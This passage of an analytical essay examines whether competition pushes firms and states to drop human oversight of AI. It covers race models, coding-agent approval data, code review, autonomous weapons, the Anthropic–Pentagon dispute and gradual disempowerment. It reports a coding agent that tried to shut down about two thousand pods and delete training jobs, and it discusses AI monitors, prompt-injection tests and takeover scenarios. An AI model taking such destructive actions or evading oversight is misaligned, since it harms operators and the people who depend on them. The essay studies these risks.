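If *α* is 30% a year, *β* is 20% and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 5% and 15%. When the yearly risk is between those cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Pacing together and racing forever are both equilibria, and each firm prefers pacing. Above 15%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by stopping at the threshold for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

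When the risk is below 5%, the firms cannot pace together permanently. A firm that always races is always at the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both firms were racing, whatever its rival does. It also earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, since the rival can't get ahead of it. Whatever the rival threatens, the firm can therefore guarantee itself the value of a joint race, which at this level of risk is more than the value of pacing together. Both firms prefer the joint race, so they are in a deadlock.

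Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms starting level at the threshold will race forever in every equilibrium if they also discount the future heavily enough. The sum of the discount rate and the risk of disaster must exceed (*α*² + *β*²)/(*α* − *β*), which is 130% a year with the numbers above. Few firms are that impatient, and the theorem doesn't show whether more patient ones would sometimes slow down.

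Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases its model. Each firm paces until it learns that the other has sped up, and then races forever. A longer delay lets a firm that speeds up build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. If the firms discount profits at 15% a year and the risk is 6%, pacing lasts only if the delay is no more than about a year. At a risk of 10%, pacing lasts even with a delay of nearly six years.

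This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safer when they know less, but their teams can't respond to one another, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, and each holds back because it expects the other to find out. Real firms decide repeatedly whether to keep human oversight, so in this respect their situation is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. Seeing what rivals do should help them, provided they would rather all keep oversight than all drop it.

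### Paying people to race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 471 people recruited online, 338 of whom entered the main analysis. Participants were paired at random, and each ran a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 unit each that round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

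A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk *p* multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Different groups played with *p* at 10%, 60% or 90%.

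If both players are always safe, they tie and each earns 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. If both are always unsafe, they also tie, but each earns an average of (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*). Both players therefore earn more on average from mutual safety when *p* is above 13.2%.

It takes a much higher risk to make safety the better choice for one player alone. A player who is always unsafe against an always-safe rival wins outright and can expect (1 − *p*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *p*), which is more than 59 until *p* reaches 51.5%. Against an always-unsafe rival, a player who stays safe gets only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so playing unsafe pays better until *p* reaches 92.1%. If players had to choose one way of playing for the whole race, the same rules would produce four different games:

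| Maximum risk *p* | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13.2% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 13.2% to 51.5% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Safe | Unsafe | Assurance game |
| Above 92.1% | Safe | Safe | Harmony |

None of the three groups played at a risk in the prisoner's dilemma range.

Real players could change their minds between rounds, which makes safety harder to sustain. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and runs only a ninth of the maximum risk, *p*. Its expected payoff is 110.4(1 − *p*/9), which is about 98 even if *p* is 100%. So a single unsafe step against a rival who never reacts is tempting at any level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han find that a safer approach, starting safe and then copying the rival's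 last move, can hold when *p* is 90%.

Participants played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The researchers added the 10% group later. Participants' taste for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, didn't predict how they played.

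The other findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that participants tended to follow their rival. Their odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe after the rival did were 1.9 times as high in one analysis. They were only 1.3 times as high in another that allowed each pair its own baseline, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

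The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to play Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler analysis that averaged over all situations, participants who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

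A £2 prize is also small compared with a company's survival, and the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. (*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play by the same rule in what it describes as an idealised race.) Still, more than a third of choices were safe at a maximum risk of 10%, even though always playing unsafe was the better strategy against either kind of fixed rival.

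### More competitors and a bigger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the industry's total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if someone builds it.

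They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that cancels the prize and makes every firm lose 20. On average, the prize is worth 8 and each firm loses 4 from the catastrophe. A single firm can expect 8 − 4 = 4. Two equally matched firms can expect 4 − 4 = 0 each, and five can expect 1.6 − 4 = −2.4 each. If one of the five quit while the others carried on, it would still expect to lose 4, so it does better by staying in. The example keeps the risk constant, but in the model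 the risk also rises with the number of firms.

In the model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify why competing AI labs go too fast. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger it creates. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power labs use for research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

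Removing the contest for the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap between the two risks. If labs first took into account all the danger they create, the contest would account for less of the gap. Averaged over both orders, it accounts for 65%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race that fast. Because Gan assumed this speed, the result helps explain such a race but doesn't predict how fast labs will go.

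Firms that use AI also have a motive to drop oversight because they can save on wages. In the ten-firm example, a firm that could win no customers by dropping oversight would lose 1 by doing so, but if it also saved 8 in wages, it would come out 7 ahead. Weakening the race for first place would therefore probably do less to preserve oversight at a freight broker than to encourage caution at an AI lab.

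### When people stop checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) studies individuals who use AI for their own work and decide how carefully to check its output. This situation is much closer to oversight than a race to build AI is. Checking takes effort, and people who skip it can get more done. Hila argues that people who would rather check can be at a disadvantage once most others have stopped, and may have to stop too, a situation Hila calls delegation lock-in.

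In Hila's formula, the benefit of a way of working is the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus a bonus for working the same way as others. If many people delegate without checking, the quality of their results eventually falls, because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the work.

Suppose each person's payoff is the quality of their work divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus of 2 if everyone else works the same way or 0 if nobody does. Checking takes an effort of 2 and gives a quality of 10. Delegating without checking takes an effort of 1 and gives a quality of 8 when few people do it, but only 4 when everyone does. If everyone checks, each person gets 7, and one who switches to delegating gets 8. If everyone delegates, each person gets 6, and one who switches back to checking gets 5. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

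Different numbers could produce a different game, however. If quality fell only to 6 when everyone delegated, each person would get 8, and everyone would be better off than if they all checked. Hila assumes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma instead of deriving them, and offers no data on how far quality falls. Hila also thinks it plausible that a lasting minority would keep checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand their work.

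The model is useful here because it shows how oversight can fail without any dramatic event. Work gets a little worse, people get a little worse at noticing, and no one's decision to stop checking stands out as the cause.

### If no disaster comes

The race models' results are bleak if the disaster is removed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, careless AI would work as well as careful AI, so any team that minded losing would cut safety to zero. In the experiment, a player would earn more by always playing unsafe, whatever the rival did, and two unsafe players would earn more than two safe ones. Fudenberg and Koh's firms would be below the lower cutoff and could not pace together permanently.

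In principle, a slow loss of human agency could restrain a firm as much as a disaster would. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about expected profit, so to them a 6% yearly chance of losing everything is equivalent to profits that shrink by 6% a year for as long as the danger lasts. With the numbers used above, the firms could therefore pace together even without the risk of a sudden disaster, if racing past the threshold gradually eroded their profits by at least 5% a year.

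Losing human agency may not reduce profits. Firms that sell to people would suffer if people had less to spend, but the automated companies in Critch and Russell's story do well by supplying one another. Coordination may also be harder in a larger market. Fudenberg and Koh's two tied firms can stay out of danger by slowing down together, but a freight market would need thousands of brokers to hold back.

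Imitation may carry over better because it doesn't depend on what the punishment is. A manager who sees a rival remove its approval step has a reason to do the same, whether or not anyone expects a catastrophe. The experiment offers some support for this, though its participants were strangers playing for a couple of pounds.

Competitors also need to know when to stop cutting safeguards. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know where the safety threshold is, and participants in the experiment could see their accumulated risk in every round. Nobody can give a freight broker a comparable figure for how much influence people have left, or say how many more firms could drop human approval before it mattered.

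## Is competition already removing people from decisions?

The freight brokers are imaginary, so their story isn't evidence that real firms and armies drop human oversight to keep up with rivals. To show that, we need evidence that people are losing their role in decisions, that competition is the reason, and that the change harms somebody outside the organisation that makes it. Any of these can be true without the others. An employee at a firm with no rivals may stop reading an AI agent's proposals out of boredom, and a firm may automate under strong competitive pressure without hurting anyone.

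The best data come from programmers, because they handed work to AI agents earlier than most people did and their tools record what they approve.

### Tired of clicking "approve"

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission each time unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. People who reach 750 sessions are presumably keener on the tool than those who quit early, so part of the difference may come from who keeps using it.

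Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving every action beforehand to watching and stepping in. This moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which still counts as oversight if somebody is actually watching. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and a programmer could well be away from the screen during those.

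By the summer, much of the remaining approval was a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users granted 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these requests. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so people seem to use their judgement when a question is worth thinking about.

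Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and once in each session replaced a routine request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check, in which another AI system reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real programmers because they weren't working on their own code. But even if real programmers caught three times as many of the commands, they would catch only about 41%, less than half the share the automated check blocked.

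On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. So people are losing their part in these small decisions, although many had already stopped paying attention.

Competition explains little of this at the level of the individual user, who can tire of approving actions without any competitive pressure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue". Gomes and McPeak, who make a rival coding tool, describe the same thing in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

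Toolmakers do compete, however. Anthropic tells customers that business users of the automated check ship about 25% more code changes than others, though this may be because keener users turned it on. It also published a test it had commissioned, in which none of 720 attempts to trick its newest agents with hidden instructions succeeded, compared with 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model in a rival tool. So toolmakers compete partly by making unattended agents safer, which is good for users but also removes a reason to have a person supervise them.

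*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can choose how much an agent does by itself, regardless of how capable it is. In the August change, for example, one company's choice of default removed the approval step for every user on those plans who had never picked a setting.

There is no sign yet that outsiders are worse off. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weak evidence that the check prevents harm, because users chose their own mode and the sessions were not a random sample, but it doesn't suggest that the check increases harm. Most of the damage in these cases, such as deleted data, also falls on the user's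 own firm rather than on outsiders.

### A firm told to double its output

The next step in software is code review, where a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

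The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. These percentages don't reflect that the company was also making 3.1 times as many changes, so the table converts them into rough numbers of changes.

| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
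|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody read had grown ninefold. The company had 3.1 times as many changes and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, much like a freight broker whose bookings outgrow its reviewers. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those that AI had written were about as likely to get a human review as the rest, so reviewers weren't singling out AI's work as safe to skip.

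The share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers also have to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

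There is therefore good evidence that people at this company are doing less of the checking, but none that its customers were harmed. It is less clear that competition was the cause. The pressure came from an executive who measured the number of finished changes, not the quality of review. He et al. note that other technology companies have also pushed their staff to use AI. Shopify made it a basic expectation, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt it. Fear of falling behind probably motivates such orders, but a monopolist could have given the same order to get cheaper software. Output also barely changed when the executive gave the order. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

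### AI companies checking their own work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Claude Code's automated check is also the default for Anthropic's own staff. In one long session, the agent was doing part of the work of building another AI system when it mistakenly tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and delete jobs that were using hundreds of chips to train AI models. The automated check, a separate AI system, stopped it.

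Anthropic reported in its autonomy study that its staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Part of the decline was therefore probably because the agent needed less help, which one would expect even at a company with no rivals.

Human review of finished code has held up better than one might expect from these figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, about the same as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights changes by contributor,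 so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, so some of them apparently had little of their code reviewed even before they had agents.

These companies also keep their most valuable work private, and a formal review may consist of only a click. But if the pattern in public code holds inside the companies, most employees still look at what AI produces, while a small group has largely stopped and accounts for a growing share of the output.

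Competition is a more plausible cause here than among ordinary programmers, because AI companies are racing one another and hope to win through faster research. Outsiders also have more at stake than they do with a broker's booking system, because an unnoticed flaw in how a company trains or tests a widely used model could affect everyone who relies on it, not only one broker's customers. But these figures don't show any such harm, or how fast the companies would have automated without rivals.

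### Weapons that can't wait for an answer

The clearest case of competition removing a person from a decision is in war, where the enemy can cut the person off directly. If a drone needs its pilot's approval for the last few hundred metres, it misses when the other side jams the radio link. In Ukraine, both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target after the link drops. The pilot has usually picked the target by then, but can no longer call off the attack.

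Speed is an older reason. Since around 1980, US warships have carried guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might have only seconds to respond. The third reason is the number of decisions. If 300 drones reach their targets within ten minutes and each decision to strike takes half a minute, an army needs 15 people working only on those decisions.

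Some weapons also find their own targets. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though the panel didn't document a specific death from such an attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but did not require a person to approve each strike.

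According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the US military says that people make the final decisions. A programmer who grants 97% of requests also makes the final decision, so how much oversight the military's arrangement provides depends on how long people have to decide and how often they say no.

People in charge of a weapon can still fail to stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The crews could override the system, but they had little time and had been trained to trust it. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, says the US military can build on this kind of experience as it expands its use of autonomous systems.

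On 30 September 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, proposed a separate organisation for that expansion, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would spread autonomous and robotic systems through all the armed services. Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, quotes Hegseth as promising "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" and notes that Congress has to approve the plan. The new command would be the military's twelfth combatant command, with the same status as those that run US operations in whole regions of the world. An internal memo of 30 November sets early deadlines for starting the command by October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

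The new command shows how much the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that people will stop approving strikes. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, describes the command's purpose as advancing autonomous capabilities across the services. That could mean weapons that fire without human approval, or drones that find their own way and then wait for permission to fire.

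### One supplier says no

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests what happens when a single company tries to keep a restriction in place. Neither side contests the main facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out two uses of its AI model, Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself) asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, arguing, among other things, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause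 into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and called their concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

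On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

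The government could easily get around one supplier's restraint by turning to another. But competition was only part of the pressure. In an ordinary market, Anthropic would have lost only the sale, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The government also tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works for the military. And if the government can use the Defense Production Act to compel a supplier, even a joint refusal by all the suppliers might have failed.

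The government also had trouble doing without Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. By April, federal agencies were reportedly adopting Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. A company whose product is clearly better than its rivals' can demand more from its customers, much as the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race can be more cautious when its lead is large.

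Less human oversight was at stake than it may seem. The dispute removed only a written restriction on using AI to kill without human approval. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The court's account of the facts also contains no instance of the military using Claude, or a rival's model, to kill without human approval.

Supporters of the Pentagon would add that it was defending human control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses. On this view, elected leaders and their officers should decide how the country fights, not a company's executives. This is a serious argument about which people should be in charge, but it doesn't settle whether a weapon should fire without any of them approving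 it.

The courts have split so far. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation that rests on a different law, with one of the three judges dissenting. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the two limits, because Lin's order leaves the department free to choose any supplier.

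### When it pays to keep people

Some firms keep people involved, or bring them back, for their own reasons. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant, said in 2025 that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted Claude Code's automated check because its engineers had grown so tired of permission requests that they were starting to bypass all checks. At Adobe, agents build and verify web pages by themselves, but engineers review the finished changes. (Airlines keep pilots in the cockpit partly because the law requires it, so they say less about what firms would choose.)

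In August, Anthropic initially left the automated check switched off only for its largest customers, to give their administrators time to examine it. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Insurers could also encourage human oversight by charging more to cover agents that nobody watches.

In early 2026, people also appeared to be involved in most of what Anthropic's agents did for outside developers. The company's researchers had Claude classify nearly a million actions. They found some form of human involvement in 73% and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. The share with human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many. If so, people will approve a smaller share of steps as tasks get longer, whether or not their employers have competitors.

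### How to tell rivalry from convenience

The evidence from software shows people withdrawing from small decisions, but there are at least three possible explanations: competition, tiredness, and AI that needs less supervision. All three tend to increase together, so a rising rate of automatic approval doesn't show which of them is responsible.

One way to separate the effect of rivalry from that of convenience and better AI would be to compare firms that face competition with firms that don't. Suppose that over two years, freight brokers in regions with several competitors go from approving 80% of bookings by hand to approving 40%, while brokers without competitors in their region go from 80% to 60%. If the regions are otherwise alike, convenience and better AI would explain about 20 percentage points of the fall in competitive regions, and rivalry would explain the other 20. In practice,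 monopolies are rarely so similar to competitive firms. Many are public utilities with special legal duties, and a firm without rivals may be slow to cut any cost, including reviewers.

Studying timing would help with that problem. If rivalry matters, a firm should cut review soon after a close competitor does, and should react less when a firm in another industry does. Researchers could also look at people who write software as a hobby. They have no competitors, so if they let actions through unchecked as often as professionals do, rivalry can't be the main reason. Anthropic's August change allows another comparison, because small teams got the new default before large companies did. If manual approval falls when the default arrives, both in markets with many competitors and in those with few, that would suggest convenience is the reason.

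Companies know which changes a person reviewed and which later caused an outage or leaked a customer's data. Comparing the two would show whether skipping reviews harms people outside the company, which a count of reversed changes cannot show.

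## Why might lost human control be hard to win back?

A firm that regrets automating can reverse the decision, as Klarna did when it went back to recruiting customer service staff. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies may not be able to do the same, which would make dropping human oversight riskier. People would need influence over firms and governments to restore human control, and by then they would have less of that influence.

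### How people could lose their influence

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today only because people influence them, explicitly through actions such as voting and implicitly by being needed. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence shrink. A strike does little to a company that doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott by people without wages barely reduces its sales.

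Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI will probably pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Loss of human control in one system then spreads to the others. If enough systems go wrong together, people can no longer command resources or change the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be permanent and could even end in human extinction, even if no AI rebels or disobeys.

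Competition pushes firms and states to take the first step, but states also have their own reasons. An AI official works around the clock and, as long as the state controls it, doesn't take bribes, build a personal following or refuse an order on principle.

The loss can also start before AI is able to do the work. A freight company that expects AI to replace its brokers in five years has little reason to train new ones now, and a student with the same expectation will choose another career. Five years later, the company needs the AI because few trained brokers are left. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

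Kulveit and colleagues argue that people still run the economy after looms, washing machines and calculators replaced some of their work because each machine did a narrow task, so people could move on to other work. AI, they argue, could compete for nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last. If that is right, high wages would be poor evidence that people's position is safe. But the model assumes that AI eventually takes over every task, which a sceptic would dispute.

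In his reply *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. He also pointed out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but that this hardly ever happens because people don't collude that well. He expects AI systems not to collude either, and thinks lasting checks and balances are much more likely than disempowerment.

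Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that human preferences could shape events without anyone being in charge, because those with power needed other people's cooperation. He added that the argument holds even if AIs don't collude, as long as each firm, government or individual hands over decisions to keep up with the others. He is right about this. In Critch and Russell's production web scenario, for example, companies shut people out by making ordinary deals with one another.

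### States that don't need their citizens

Oil-rich states, which depend less on their citizens, are the closest real-world parallel. Their governments can also use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that relies on taxes from AI companies to behave similarly.

An oil state still needs human soldiers and police, so a state with automated security forces could depend on its people even less. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

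However, Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with the argument, doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. In this view, people's leverage comes from their ability to stop working or to rebel. If so, oil states are a weaker guide to what AI might do, because their governments still face both threats.

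### When one loss causes another

If the economy stopped needing people, they might turn to the state for protection. If AI replaced most freight brokers and truck drivers, for example, the government could support them with a tax on AI profits. They would still have an income, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes and so had less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people solve an economic problem by depending more heavily on the state.

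Companies can also use their profits to influence the state and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades through lobbying and advertising. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities. That safeguard would not apply to ideas that AI systems could produce and spread without people.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that last point but has several objections to the rest. In the comments, he asks why the economy, culture and state wouldn't help keep one another good, since they start out fairly good. Kulveit and colleagues' paper has a partial answer. Firms, governments and individuals each have their own incentives to use more AI, so all three systems face pressure in the same direction.

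How much influence people lose in total depends heavily on the strength of these links. Suppose losing 10 points of influence over the economy causes people to lose 5 points of influence over the state, which causes a further loss of 2.5 points, and so on. The losses add up to 20 points. In general, if each loss causes another *r* times as large, the total is the first loss divided by 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 100 points, and if *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured *r*, and even a low value wouldn't help much if competition kept causing new losses.

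A backlash would lower *r* and could make it negative, meaning people would recover part of what they first lost. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which doesn't fit the history of technology. People have repeatedly organised to resist or redirect inventions, and they react to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has done.

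Resistance works better while firms and states still need people. If the fear of losing control provokes strikes and political conflict early on, as Jedlička thinks it might, people would be using their leverage while they still had it. If they waited until automation had made them poorer, a strike might no longer work. Davidson thinks people can leave a gradual problem until later, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Waiting is reasonable if the problem becomes easier to see faster than it becomes harder to fix. But 80,000 Hours describes how a company's board might try to overrule its AI and see the share price plummet because the AI had a much better business strategy.

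### Do the owners stay in charge?

Davidson's main economic objection is that humans will own the AI. If neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Aligned AI could invest the money for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people.

In a reply labelled "very rough", Kulveit argued that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them, so people who lived on investments would rely heavily on the state. A co-author added that somebody who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. Kulveit also distinguished formal power from real power, using the example of Britain's tax authority. It is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say over what it collects or how the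 government spends the money.

Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament overthrew James II, and later kings gave up most of their remaining power after seeing what had happened to others. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. Still, it shows that a person can keep a title to something long after losing control of it.

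Property can also lose its importance while its owners keep every legal right to it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the blogger Beren Millidge, who points out that English landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting from a strong position. Nobody had to take their land, because others grew rich faster. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines.

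Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital, and that economic power would become highly concentrated. The disagreement is therefore about whether a few people would stay in control or nobody would. Davidson has a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives most people little reassurance, because an out-of-work truck driver with no shares would have little influence either way.

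### Outgrowing those who refuse

So far, firms and governments have lost control by choosing to automate. But people could lose control even if most firms refused, because the few that dropped oversight might grow faster.

Suppose firms without human oversight start with 1% of a market, and their yearly growth rate is higher than everyone else's by *s*. The ratio of their combined size to that of the other firms starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of *e*<sup>*st*</sup> over *t* years. They reach half the market after ln(99)/*s* years, or about 4.6/*s*, when the ratio is 1. That is about 46 years if *s* is 10% and 9 years if it is 50%.

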